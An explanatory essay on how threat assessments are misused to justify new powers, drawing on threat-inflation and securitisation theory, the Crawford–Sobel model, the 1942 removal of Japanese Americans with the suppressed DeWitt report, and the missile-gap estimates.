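# Misuse of threat assessments to justify gaining power

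## What a threat assessment is and how it can serve the assessor

A threat assessment is an analysis of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and who or what could cause it. Intelligence agencies write them about foreign armies and terrorist groups, ministries about floods and epidemics, and companies about dangers to their customers or from their own products. Legislators, courts and the public rely on these assessments when deciding whether to grant someone a new power, such as to detain people, search their records or keep a competitor out of a market. Often the body that writes the assessment would also receive the power. This arrangement makes sense because the people who know most about a danger are usually those whose job is to deal with it, but it also means they can use the assessment for their own ends.

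### What goes into an assessment

Most official methods break a risk into the same few parts. *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives the common formula: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The threat is whoever or whatever could cause harm, vulnerability is a weakness that exposes the target to that harm, and consequence is the damage that would follow. For deliberate attacks, analysts split the threat into capability (the ability to carry out an attack) and intent (the desire to do so). British officials combine attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets into a single likelihood, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*.

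Suppose analysts put the chance that a group will attempt a certain attack this year at 10%, and the chance that an attempt would succeed at 20%. The likelihood of a successful attack is then 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If a successful attack would cost the public £1 billion, the expected loss is £20 million. Because these figures are multiplied, an analyst who raises the first guess from 10% to 25% raises the likelihood to 5% and the expected loss to £50 million, even though the facts about the target and the damage are the same.

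That first guess is also the one least constrained by evidence. Assessors can consult flood records or have engineers inspect a dam, but they can't directly observe what other people intend. The 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* says that officials assess the likelihood of malicious attacks "more subjectively" than that of natural hazards, and it plots the two on separate charts for that reason.

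None of this makes the method unsound. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the breakdown into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and endorsed four criteria from the department's own planning documents: a risk assessment should be documented, reproducible, defensible and complete. But outsiders can seldom tell whether an assessment meets these criteria, because reproducing a calculation requires its inputs, and for security threats those are mostly secret. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is only the "external version" of a fuller, classified National Security Risk Assessment. Readers can see the estimates but not the reports from informants and intercepts behind them.

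Cost is an obstacle too. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, points out that few organizations can afford the satellites needed to locate another country's missiles, so nearly all information about such threats comes from the government or from analysts with ties to it. Citizens also have little reason to pay for a second opinion, because the cost of a needless security measure is spread across everyone, while the benefit goes to a few agencies and contractors who have a strong reason to argue for it. A company that warns of a danger inside its own network or laboratory has the same information advantage over its audience, because it holds the test results.

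### Threat inflation, politicisation, securitisation and capture

Scholars have several names for this problem, of which "threat inflation" is the broadest. The American campaign for the 2003 invasion of Iraq revived the study of it. Thrall and Cramer, the political scientists who edited *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, define it as an effort by elites to create concern beyond what disinterested analysis would justify. Their contributors disagree about whether its cause is the balance of power between states, domestic politics, psychology, or shared ideas that make some dangers seem greater than others. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as knowing exaggeration. Rosenberg uses "threat emphasis" for cases where an official sincerely believes the danger is enormous and plays on fear to get something done about it,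 but grants that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the official's intentions. The wider definition is therefore more practical, because an outsider can sometimes compare the alarm with the evidence without first establishing what the official believed.

A threat assessment can exaggerate a danger using only true statements. The Cato Institute chapter gives the example of someone who warns beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, and backs the warning with true stories of helicopter skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The warning leaves out the probability of an avalanche on the beginners' slope.

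Politicisation of intelligence, unlike threat inflation, concerns the analysis behind an alarm. It means shaping that analysis, or the public use of it, to fit a policy already preferred. In *The Perils of Politicization*, the former CIA officer Pillar writes that policymakers quote intelligence misleadingly in public and that policy preferences influence analysts' judgments. He thinks direct pressure on analysts is uncommon and often fails. But they know what their superiors want to hear, as any newspaper reader would, and they know that unwelcome findings can bring a cutting remark, exclusion from meetings or the loss of a post.

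Politicised assessments can understate a danger as easily as they can exaggerate it. In 1962 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the mistake weakened the standing of the intelligence chief, John McCone, in the Kennedy White House. Pillar recounts that some months later McCone sent back a gloomy draft about the war in Vietnam and told the analysts to heed officials who were more hopeful about the war. The analysts revised the draft, but the first version proved right, and McCone apologised to them.

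Assessors also sometimes exaggerate a threat when they have no policy to promote. In Just Security's *Hyping the Terrorist Threat*, a former CIA terrorism analyst recalled that managers kept phrases like "reduced threat" out of assessments because they feared their resources would be cut, and preferred to call the threat "diffuse". The analyst had never encountered politicisation in the usual sense and called this "bureaucratization". This is one person's recollection, but it fits what one would expect of an office whose budget depends on the threat remaining serious.

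A charge of politicisation can itself serve a political purpose. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, fired the heads of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the government's joint assessments, after it produced one that undercut the legal basis for deporting Venezuelan migrants. According to *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* (Betts, 2025), she then moved the council to her own headquarters, which a spokesperson said was "to end the weaponization and politicization" of intelligence and critics saw as an attempt to impose a policy line. The order of events is on record, but each side infers the motive in its own favour.

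Securitisation theory shifts attention to the audience. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lays out its parts. Someone in authority declares that a thing with a claim to survive (a state, an economy, a species) faces an existential threat. If the relevant audience accepts the declaration, it also accepts measures outside the normal rules. Until then, the declaration is only a "securitising move". It is a speech act, like "I do" at a wedding, because the words change the situation as well as describing it. Unlike the other ideas, this helps to explain why one danger leads to emergency powers and a deadlier one does not. Road accidents kill far more people in a typical year than terrorists do, yet no government suspends civil rights over them. The theory does not address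 whether a given threat is real, and a true alarm can securitise an issue as well as a false one.

Critics have found the theory too focused on spectacular emergencies. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, observes that liberal democracies seldom suspend the law and instead pass new statutes or apply existing powers to new targets. She would count a securitisation as successful when an official identifies a threat, acts, and justifies the action by that threat, whether or not any audience has approved. Her first point is sound, because a power created by ordinary statute is still a new power. Leaving out the audience is a drawback, at least for studying misuse, because a legislature or court that must approve the action could still resist a bad assessment.

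Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or firm steers regulation to its own advantage. It concerns companies, which the other three ideas mostly leave aside. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require strong evidence for it. The accuser has to give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Showing that an industry benefits is not enough. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". They are as strict about colourful documents. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had set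 up could be made useful to the railroads. The letter establishes only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, though scholars went on quoting it as evidence that capture had occurred.

### The forms that misuse takes

These theories describe causes and settings. What the assessor actually does wrong comes in four forms, and the examples here are invented.

- *Suppression*: the assessor withholds contrary evidence from those who decide. A harbour police force asks for the power to search any boat without a warrant, and leaves out of its report that two years of searches have turned up nothing.
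- *Exaggeration*: the assessor states likelihood, scale or certainty too strongly. A health ministry tells parliament that an outbreak will reach the capital, when its own epidemiologists put the chance at one in five.
- *After-the-fact justification*: the assessor writes the assessment to support a decision already made. A minister bans a march on Monday and on Tuesday commissions the study of how dangerous it would have been.
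- *Unsupported remedy*: the threat is real but does not justify the power claimed. A water company proves that someone could poison its reservoir, and asks for a law to close down the rival supplier.

They often occur together, but each is detected differently. Suppression usually comes to light only when somebody opens the files. Exaggeration shows when the public statement can be compared with the internal one, and a late justification may be clear from the dates alone. Detecting an unsupported remedy requires no secret information, because anyone can accept the threat in full and still ask how closing the rival supplier would keep poison out of the reservoir.

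### Misuse and honest error

People also get threats wrong in good faith, because evidence is thin, analysts are tired, and the adversary tries to mislead them. Even conscientious officials have an incentive to err toward alarm since, as Rosenberg notes, an official usually faces worse consequences for understating a danger than for overstating it. Pillar adds that the policymaker who overrules the analysts is sometimes right, and that analysts have no professional code for determining which disagreements are honest.

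According to the Cato Institute chapter, scholars are too quick to attribute faulty threat assessments to honest error. If leaders simply misperceive threats, the remedy is better analysis, which flatters analysts and threatens no powerful institution. This criticism has some merit, but a general suspicion about scholars' habits is not evidence that a particular assessment was misused, and the burden of proof must remain with whoever alleges misuse.

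The outcome cannot meet that burden either. A careful assessor who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% will look like an alarmist nineteen times in twenty, because no disaster will follow. An assessor who knows the chance is 2% but reports 20% will appear to have been right one time in fifty. A successful precaution also prevents the event that would have vindicated the warning. In the 2012 presidential debates, Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the country's greatest geopolitical threat, and Romney suffered politically for seeming to overstate the threat. His claim looked more reasonable after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though the evidence available in 2012 had not changed. Misuse can instead be shown from records of what the assessors knew at the time, what they wrote to one another, and what they told the people who had to decide.

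### When the assessor and the public want different things

A simple calculation shows how an interest can bias an assessment without its author acting in bad faith. Suppose a measure costs the public 40 and would avert a loss of 1,000. If *p* is the probability of the loss, the measure saves 1,000 × *p* on average, so it is worth taking only when *p* is above 4%. If the true probability is 2%, the public would pay 40 to save 20 on average.

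Suppose the agency that makes the assessment gains 30 from the new power, through a bigger budget or a protected position, neither of which benefits the public. Suppose too that the agency counts the public's costs and savings in full, then adds its own gain.

| True probability | Average loss averted | Net result for the public | Net result as the agency counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | −35 | −5 |
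| 2% | 20 | −20 | +10 |
| 5% | 50 | +10 | +40 |

The agency breaks even at 1%, since 10 + 30 = 40. Below 1% even the agency does not want the measure, and above 4% everyone does. Between 1% and 4%, the agency favours a measure that the public should refuse. At 2%, for example, it must report more than 4% to win approval. It can do this without forging anything, by raising its guess about intent from 10% to 25%, as in the earlier calculation, which yields 5%. Outsiders would struggle to prove that 10% was the better guess.

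A public that believes the report loses 20. It may not do much better if it knows that the agency will report more than 4% whenever the truth is above 1%, because it can then only read the report as "above 1%". Suppose the public had thought every level from 0 to 6% equally likely. The average of the levels above 1% is 3.5%, which is below 4%, so it is sensible to refuse the measure. The public will then also refuse in years when the true figure is 5% or 6% and the measure would have been worthwhile.

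### The Crawford–Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) gives a general economic model of this problem, in which an expert knows the truth, an audience must act on the expert's word, and the two want different things. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the audience cannot verify it. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) works through the simplest version, in which the threat level *x* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The audience chooses a response *y* and wants it to match the threat, so its loss is (*y* − *x*)². The assessor wants a response that is higher by a fixed bias *b*, so its loss is (*y* − *x* − *b*)². Because the losses are squared, a large miss is much worse than a small one.

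The audience cannot rely on exact reports in this setting. With a bias of 0.1, an assessor who sees a threat of 0.5 and expects to be believed will report 0.6. An audience that expects this will subtract 0.1, which gives the assessor reason to add 0.2, and the figures soon carry no information. Coarse messages can still be informative, because exaggerating from "low" to "high" would raise the audience's estimate well above the one the assessor wants.

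So let there be two messages, "low" for threats below some cut-off *c* and "high" for threats above it. An audience that hears "low" knows only that the threat lies between 0 and *c*, and its best response is the midpoint, *c*/2. On hearing "high" it responds with the midpoint of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. For the messages to be credible, an assessor who sees a threat exactly at the cut-off must have no preference between them. Otherwise assessors just to one side of it would switch. The assessor's ideal response there, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

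*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = ¼ + *c*/2

which gives

*c* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3. "Low" draws a response of 0.15 and "high" a response of 0.65, and an assessor at the cut-off, whose ideal is 0.4, is 0.25 away from each. "High" has to cover every level from 0.3 to 1. An attempt at three messages fails at this bias, since three need a bias below one twelfth, or about 0.083. And as *b* rises to 0.25 the cut-off falls to zero, so the "low" range vanishes. From there on nothing the assessor says is credible, and the audience responds with 0.5 whatever it hears. Heller computed the best that the audience can do at various levels of bias:

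| Bias | Credible messages | Audience's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 |

In the model, bias makes the audience overreact to smaller threats and also deprives it of true warnings about large ones. A threat of 0.35 draws a response of 0.65, but so does a threat of 0.95, which is close to the worst possible. An assessor who truthfully reports the larger threat can't show how serious it is, because a less alarmed assessor would also have used any words available to describe it.

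The assessor loses too. Since the audience's responses are right on average, the assessor's average loss is the audience's loss plus *b*², or 0.0408 at a bias of 0.1. If the audience could observe the threat for itself, the assessor's loss would be only *b*², or 0.01. On these assumptions, a mildly biased assessor should welcome an outside check, though the model leaves out the risk of exposing secrets.

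It also assumes that the audience knows the size of the bias and allows for it perfectly, so that nobody is fooled on average. Real audiences often don't know what an assessor stands to gain. Plain exaggeration then works until they find out, and after that they are less likely to believe a more accurate warning.

### Questions to put to an assessment

These points raise four questions about any threat assessment that comes with a request for power. The questions apply to companies as much as to governments, and also to critics who call a threat inflated, since critics can have interests too. A bad answer to one of them is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove misuse by itself.

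1. *Did the assessment precede the decision?* Leaders commonly reach their conclusions early, Pillar writes, and devote most of their attention to mobilising support for them. An assessment that comes afterwards may still be accurate, but it cannot have been the reason for the decision.
2. *Did those who decided see the contrary evidence?* Politicisation works by selection far more often than by falsehood, so checking that each stated fact is true will not settle the matter. One has to know what the assessors left out, and whether they knew of it.
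3. *Did its author gain?* Gains include budgets, market share, reputation and safety from blame. Noll's warning applies, because somebody gains from almost any measure. A gain supplies a motive and tells the audience how large a discount to consider.
4. *Could an outsider check it and change the result?* This takes someone who gains nothing from the conclusion and whom the author does not control, with access to the evidence and the authority to act on it. A reviewer who may read everything and alter nothing fails the test, and so does a court that could strike the measure down but never sees the evidence.

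## The removal of Japanese Americans, 1942 to 1988

In 1942 the US Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast, and the government held them in inland camps. President Franklin Roosevelt had signed Executive Order 9066 on 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The order let the secretary of war and the commanders he chose exclude anyone from areas they designated as military. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the army in the western states, used it against a whole ethnic group on grounds of "military necessity", and the Supreme Court accepted that reason in 1943 and 1944. Researchers later found papers from the army and the government's lawyers that let readers compare what officials knew with what they told the Court.

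### DeWitt's case for removal

DeWitt sent his written recommendation to Washington on 14 February 1942, five days before the order. Congress created the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians in 1980 to review the removal. The commission examined the recommendation in a chapter of its report, available as the National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066*. DeWitt asserted that Japanese Americans were organised and ready for concerted action. He conceded that none had committed sabotage so far, but took this as a sign that sabotage was coming. The commission found that by the time DeWitt sent the recommendation, War Department officials had mostly stopped asking whether to remove people and were working out how to do it.

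DeWitt gave his full justification in 1943, long after the removal, in the Western Defense Command's *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942*. He wrote that people on shore had been signalling to Japanese submarines with lamps and illegal radios. He cited hundreds of reports of signals every night, and submarine attacks on nearly every ship that left a West Coast port in the weeks after Pearl Harbor. He also wrote that nobody could reliably tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones.

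### What other agencies had found

Roosevelt had received a calmer assessment in the autumn of 1941, before the war began, from Curtis Munson, a Chicago businessman who gathered intelligence informally for the White House. Munson reported that few Japanese Americans on the coast were dangerous, and that the share was no larger than in other ethnic groups. Lieutenant Commander K. D. Ringle of Naval Intelligence had helped break a Japanese spy ring by secretly entering the consulate in Los Angeles. In late January 1942, he estimated that about 3% of Japanese Americans, or 3,500 people nationwide, were potential saboteurs or spies, and he thought the authorities could identify them individually.

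J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, told the attorney general that the demand for mass removal came from political pressure rather than facts. He trusted Japanese Americans less than Munson and Ringle did, and doubted that those born in America would stay loyal during an invasion. His offices in Seattle and San Diego strongly favoured removal. But according to the commission, none of the intelligence services recommended it.

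The signalling claim was the easiest to check, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) monitored the radio spectrum on the coast day and night. Its staff identified hundreds of suspicious signals just by listening, and all were legitimate. That left 760 reports between December 1941 and July 1942 that needed a field investigation. In a letter to the attorney general, the FCC (1944) gave the results:

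| What investigators found | Reports |
|---|---|
| No radio signal at all | 641 |
| Lawful stations, including 29 of the US Army's and Navy's own and 10 in Japanese territory | 116 |
| Home record players with a very short-range transmitter | 3 |

DeWitt may at first have believed the reports. Fly (1944), in *Memo from James Fly to Francis Biddle*, blamed the army's untrained radio operators, who took bearings on stations in Tokyo and reported them as spies in California. But Fly, the FCC's chairman, also quoted the record of a meeting on 9 January 1942 at which one of his officials explained the monitoring system to DeWitt and his staff. The FCC kept them informed from then on. DeWitt still told the secretary of war on 3 February that spies were in regular contact with submarines, and he repeated the claim in the Final Report more than a year later. An honest mistake could plausibly explain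 what he said in the first weeks of the war, but it is a much less plausible explanation for his repeating the claim in 1943.

In 1942, much of the evidence against the claimed threat was available to the officials who decided on removal. Munson's findings went to Roosevelt, the War Department and DeWitt's command, and Francis Biddle, the attorney general, told the president over lunch that he thought mass removal unnecessary. Ringle twice travelled to San Francisco to see Colonel Karl Bendetsen, who became DeWitt's chief aide for the removal, but did not manage to meet him. Officials mostly disregarded this evidence at the time and suppressed it later, when they had to defend the policy in court.

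DeWitt had a personal reason to prefer too much caution to too little. The army had dismissed General Short, its commander in Hawaii, after Pearl Harbor, and DeWitt said he was "not going to be a second General Short". White farmers' associations, which competed with Japanese American growers, lobbied for removal and assured politicians that food production would not suffer. DeWitt's racial views may have mattered more than either of these interests. In January 1943 he told another general that there was no such thing as a loyal Japanese.

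### How the War Department changed the report

That belief caused trouble for the government's lawyers. Gordon Hirabayashi, a 24-year-old student in Seattle, had broken the army's curfew and refused to report for removal, and the Supreme Court was due to hear his appeal on 10 May 1943. The lawyers planned to argue that the army had lacked the time to hold individual loyalty hearings. But in the first version of the Final Report, which DeWitt sent to Washington on 15 April, he wrote that the problem was "not that there was insufficient time", since in his view no amount of time would have been enough.

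Voorhees (1986), the federal judge who reopened *Hirabayashi v. United States*, used messages and telephone transcripts to reconstruct what followed. The sequence is a court's finding of fact.

On 19 April John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, complained to Bendetsen by telephone that DeWitt had printed the report without consulting Washington. Within a week Bendetsen had oral instructions to revise it. DeWitt replied on 27 April that he would not consent to any change over his signature. McCloy then suggested, through Bendetsen, that DeWitt drop the statement that exclusion must last for the whole war, say that time had been short, and soften the criticism of the Justice Department. On 5 May DeWitt still objected, but said he did not want to harm the government's case in the Supreme Court. Four days later he gave way. Bendetsen passed on DeWitt's orders to recall every copy from the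 War Department and to have the department's records of receiving the report destroyed.

The War Department listed 55 changes in all. Some of the wording shows what they did:

| Subject | First version, April 1943 | Official version, June 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| How long exclusion was needed | "for the duration of the present war" | Phrase deleted |
| Why the army held no hearings | Nobody could separate loyal from disloyal, however long it took | There was "no ready means" of doing so, and "time was of the essence" |
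| What DeWitt had wanted from the Justice Department | The War Department should "induce" it to act | The War Department should "acquaint" it with the need to act |

On 29 June an officer certified that he had watched the burning of the proofs and drafts of the original report. The appeal court's opinion in *Hirabayashi v. US* (Schroeder, 1987) cites his certificate.

McCloy may have sincerely believed in the new wording. When DeWitt told him in January 1943 that removal made sense only if nobody could determine loyalty, McCloy answered that the army had acted because it "couldn't sort them out immediately". But the Final Report was supposed to give DeWitt's reasons for his orders, and McCloy had it altered to give different ones. That April, McCloy told Bendetsen "We never thought about it" when discussing the lack of any plan for loyal people after their removal, according to the commission's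 text at the National Archives.

### What the government's lawyers knew

The Justice Department did not have the first version of DeWitt's report. Edward Ennis, who was in charge of preparing the government's brief, asked for the report and was lent a few pages torn out of a copy. Judge Voorhees accepted that the department's lawyers had not knowingly concealed DeWitt's reason, but he held the government responsible because the War Department was part of the government.

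The government's lawyers knew about Ringle's report. In a Department of Justice memorandum, Ennis warned Solicitor General Charles Fahy, who represented the government before the Supreme Court, that Naval Intelligence had advised selective removal. Ennis thought they might have a duty to tell the justices, and that silence "might approximate the suppression of evidence". It was somewhat unclear whom Ringle spoke for, since Naval Intelligence never issued a single statement of its position. Fahy did not mention the report. He told the Court that circumstances had ruled out individual hearings, and stressed the danger of a Japanese invasion. Muller's *Hirabayashi and the Invasion Evasion* presents archival evidence that the military expected no invasion and was not planning for one when it ordered the mass measures.

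The Court ruled unanimously against Hirabayashi on 21 June 1943. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that the justices could not reject the military's judgment that there were disloyal people whose number could not be "precisely and quickly ascertained". The Court considered only the curfew conviction because his two sentences ran concurrently.

By the time Fred Korematsu's appeal against the exclusion order itself came up in 1944, the War Department had published the revised Final Report, and the signalling claim was in the newspapers. Ennis asked Biddle to get the facts from the FCC, and complained in the Department of Justice's *Memo regarding DeWitt's Final Report* (1944) that the army had deliberately avoided showing the report to his department before publication. Hoover had already sent a rebuttal, *Reported Bombing and Shelling of the West Coast*, in which he wrote that the FBI had investigated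 every complaint of signalling to ships and had confirmed none.

Ennis and his colleague John Burling therefore added a footnote to the draft brief, warning that DeWitt's account of the signalling conflicted with "information in the possession of the Department of Justice" and asking the Court not to take judicial notice of it (accept it as fact without proof). Fahy changed the quoted phrase to "the views of this Department", which made a conflict of evidence look like a difference of opinion. In a memorandum titled *Korematsu v. U.S.*, Burling protested to a superior that DeWitt's statements were "intentional falsehoods", because the FCC had reported to DeWitt in detail. It is well documented that DeWitt had the information, but Burling inferred that DeWitt knew his statements were false.

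The War Department objected even to the weaker footnote. On 30 September McCloy telephoned Fahy, who stopped the printing at about noon. A Captain Fisher then came to Fahy's office. *Memo to Edward Ennis from J.L. Burling* (Burling, 1944) records that Fisher would not defend the accuracy of the report but wanted no criticism of it in the brief. Two days later the lawyers read Fisher two alternatives over the telephone and let him choose the one that displeased the War Department least. In the final footnote they wrote only that they relied on the Final Report for facts recited in the brief. The justices could not have learned from it that two federal agencies had investigated the signalling and found nothing.

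At the hearing in October 1944, Justice Felix Frankfurter asked whether the exclusion order would have been lawful if DeWitt had seen no danger and had used the war to act on his hostility. Fahy agreed that it would not, but denied that the report showed this. He was referring to the revised version and did not know another existed. Irons, in *Fancy Dancing in the Marble Palace*, accuses Fahy of deliberately misleading the Court on two crucial issues. The justices upheld Korematsu's conviction by six votes to three. In his dissent, Frank Murphy attacked the claim that "time was of the essence", unaware that the War Department had inserted those words.

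Neither the lawyers nor the justices were an effective outside check. Ennis and Burling, the lawyers, could see much of the evidence but could not make the government disclose it, and the justices, who could have struck down the orders, saw little of it.

### The commission's findings and the defence of the decision

The correction began by chance late in 1982, when Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for the commission, noticed a copy of the Final Report on an archivist's desk at the National Archives and realised that its wording differed from the published text. It was the only known surviving copy of the first version. Meanwhile, Peter Irons, a political scientist, had found the Justice Department's internal memoranda.

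The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians concluded that military necessity had not justified the removal, and blamed racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and a failure of political leadership. In the second part of its report, *Personal Justice Denied* (1983), it recommended an apology and payments to survivors.

The decision still has defenders, and their case is better than DeWitt's own. By February 1942 Japan had crippled the Pacific Fleet and was winning almost everywhere, its submarines were attacking ships off California, and the experts had just failed to foresee Pearl Harbor. A commander who waited for proof of sabotage might have got it only after an aircraft factory had burned. David Lowman, a career officer of the National Security Agency, also drew on Magic, the programme that decrypted Japan's diplomatic cables. In May 1941 the consulate in Los Angeles told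 Tokyo that it had contacts among second-generation Japanese in the US Army and in aircraft plants. Very few officials could read these cables, and none could cite them in public without revealing that the code was broken, which might explain why the public justification was so poor.

The cables are good evidence that Japan wanted to recruit Japanese Americans, but weaker evidence that it succeeded, because a consulate has reason to boast to its own ministry, and Tokyo had also told its diplomats to recruit Communists, union members and Black Americans. The intelligence services already knew that Japan had been spying and still saw no need for mass removal. By 16 February the Justice Department was holding 2,192 Japanese nationals as suspects. McCloy and Bendetsen, the two witnesses closest to the removal decision, told the commission that it was not based on actual incidents of espionage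 or sabotage.

Even if Lowman was right about the cables, they would justify watching or arresting suspects, as Hoover had proposed, but not removing infants and the elderly. In Hawaii, which Japan had attacked, the army never removed the Japanese population as a whole. The three attacks on the coast that DeWitt cited as proof of help from the shore do not support the removal either, since all of them came after Roosevelt had signed the order. The last was in September 1942, after the army had removed Japanese Americans from the area.

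### The reopened convictions

Hirabayashi and Korematsu went back to court in 1983 to seek writs of *coram nobis*, a rarely used procedure that lets a court correct a fundamental error of fact after a sentence has been served. A judge in San Francisco set aside Korematsu's conviction that November. After a full hearing in Hirabayashi's case, Voorhees found that the suppressed version would have mattered because it weakened the case for deferring to the military. Judges defer to generals who say that time is short because they have no expertise in how soon an enemy might attack, but they routinely decide whether a particular person is telling the truth. Voorhees reasoned that if the Supreme Court had known DeWitt's real reason, which was that he thought such decisions were impossible, it would not have had to defer to him. Ennis testified that it would have been "very dangerous" to take DeWitt's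 position before the justices.

On appeal the government conceded that DeWitt had acted on racist views and had not made a military judgment that time was short. It argued that the Supreme Court should have known this anyway, since Hirabayashi's lawyers had quoted DeWitt telling reporters that "a Jap is a Jap". Schroeder rejected the argument because the defence had offered little more than a newspaper clipping, while the government was in a far better position to know the truth and the Court gave special credence to the Solicitor General's word.

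It is harder to say how much candour would have achieved. Voorhees vacated only the conviction for refusing to report for removal, because he was sure that the justices would have upheld the milder curfew even if they had seen the original report. The appeal court disagreed and vacated both convictions in 1987. In 1943 William Douglas wrote that the wisdom of the army's decision was "not for us to review", which supports Voorhees's caution, since a judge who takes that view may not look closely at contrary evidence even when the government supplies it. But three justices dissented in *Korematsu* without having seen the FCC's figures or DeWitt's first draft, so two more votes would have reversed the result. Because the Court deferred to the government, it depended on the government to be candid, and the government withheld the evidence that would have been most useful to justices who doubted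 its case.

The Civil Liberties Act of 1988 gave a formal apology and $20,000 to each surviving detainee. The Solicitor General's office did not acknowledge its part until May 2011, six years after Korematsu died. In *Confession of Error*, acting Solicitor General Katyal admitted that Fahy had failed to tell the Court about the Ringle report or the FBI and FCC findings that discredited the signalling claim.

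## The missile gap and Team B

Between 1957 and 1961 many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, a difference they called the "missile gap". The Supreme Court had heard only one official account of the danger in the Japanese American cases, but now the armed services and the CIA gave the president competing forecasts. They drew these from much the same evidence, and until 1961 every forecast was far too high. In 1976 the government let a team of outsiders write a rival to the official estimate of Soviet strategy.

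### The Gaither report

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 7 November the Security Resources Panel, a group of experts, gave President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually called the Gaither report after the panel's chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the government had wanted a study of fallout shelters and civil defence, and more than ninety people took part.

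The panel went well beyond shelters, warning that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most of the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear arm, before they could take off. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on shelters.

Eisenhower kept the report secret, but most of its recommendations soon appeared in the Washington Post. Readers learned that experts wanted a build-up but could not examine the reasoning behind it. According to National Security Council minutes, Vice President Richard Nixon saw no particular harm in publishing the recommendations, but worried that publishing the timetable of American weakness might alarm allies. The government did not agree to release the full text until January 1973, after an appeal by The New York Times.

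The bombers really were vulnerable, because SAC kept them on a small number of unprotected bases. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that the Air Force took up dispersal and airborne patrols, which supported its requests for more and newer aircraft. But it resisted putting bombers in hardened shelters, which might have cost $10 billion and weakened the case for those requests.

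### Where the figure of 500 came from

A few years earlier, Air Force analysts had predicted a "bomber gap", with the Soviets having about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. They assumed that the Moscow factory built its Bison bombers in batches of ten. In photographs of the planes, CIA economists found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19, so they concluded that the batches were of five. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* showed the president's staff how this changed the forecasts for 1960. The 1957 estimate had forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers, and the 1958 estimate forecast 100 to 200.

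Kaplan argues that the Air Force then replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. The documents don't prove the substitution, but they show that the number had little basis. A footnote in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) calls 500 missiles an "arbitrarily defined" threshold for a substantial force. In August 1958, analysts cautioned again, in an estimate published as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, that the numbers measured Soviet capacity and did not represent "an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

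Later that month Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force, wrote to Eisenhower that the CIA expected the Soviets to have 500 ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. The figure was a guess at what Soviet factories could produce, but the letter presented it as a prediction of what they would produce. Either Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, left the caveat out of his briefings or Symington left it out of the letter.

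In *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington complained that even this was too low. The CIA had counted six Soviet ICBM tests, while Symington cited two sources who had counted about 80 and about 55. He had taken Thomas Lanphier to see Dulles about the discrepancy. He named Lanphier in the letter but did not mention that Lanphier was assistant to the president of Convair, the company that made the Atlas, America's first ICBM.

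Lanphier's argument was reasonable. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty test flights before it was reliable, so a country that had made six could hardly have 500 missiles ready within three years. He inferred that there had been more tests. An interagency committee under an Air Force colonel searched for them, found none, and suggested that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff concluded from the same mismatch between the tests and the forecast that the forecast was wrong.

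### The agencies' forecasts

National Intelligence Estimates are the joint assessments of the American intelligence agencies, and any agency can add a dissent. The table compares their forecasts with the number of Soviet launchers that two CIA historians, Parkinson and Potter, later reported. The first two forecasts are of missiles, and the rest are of missiles on launchers.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Dissents on numbers | Later known to be deployed |
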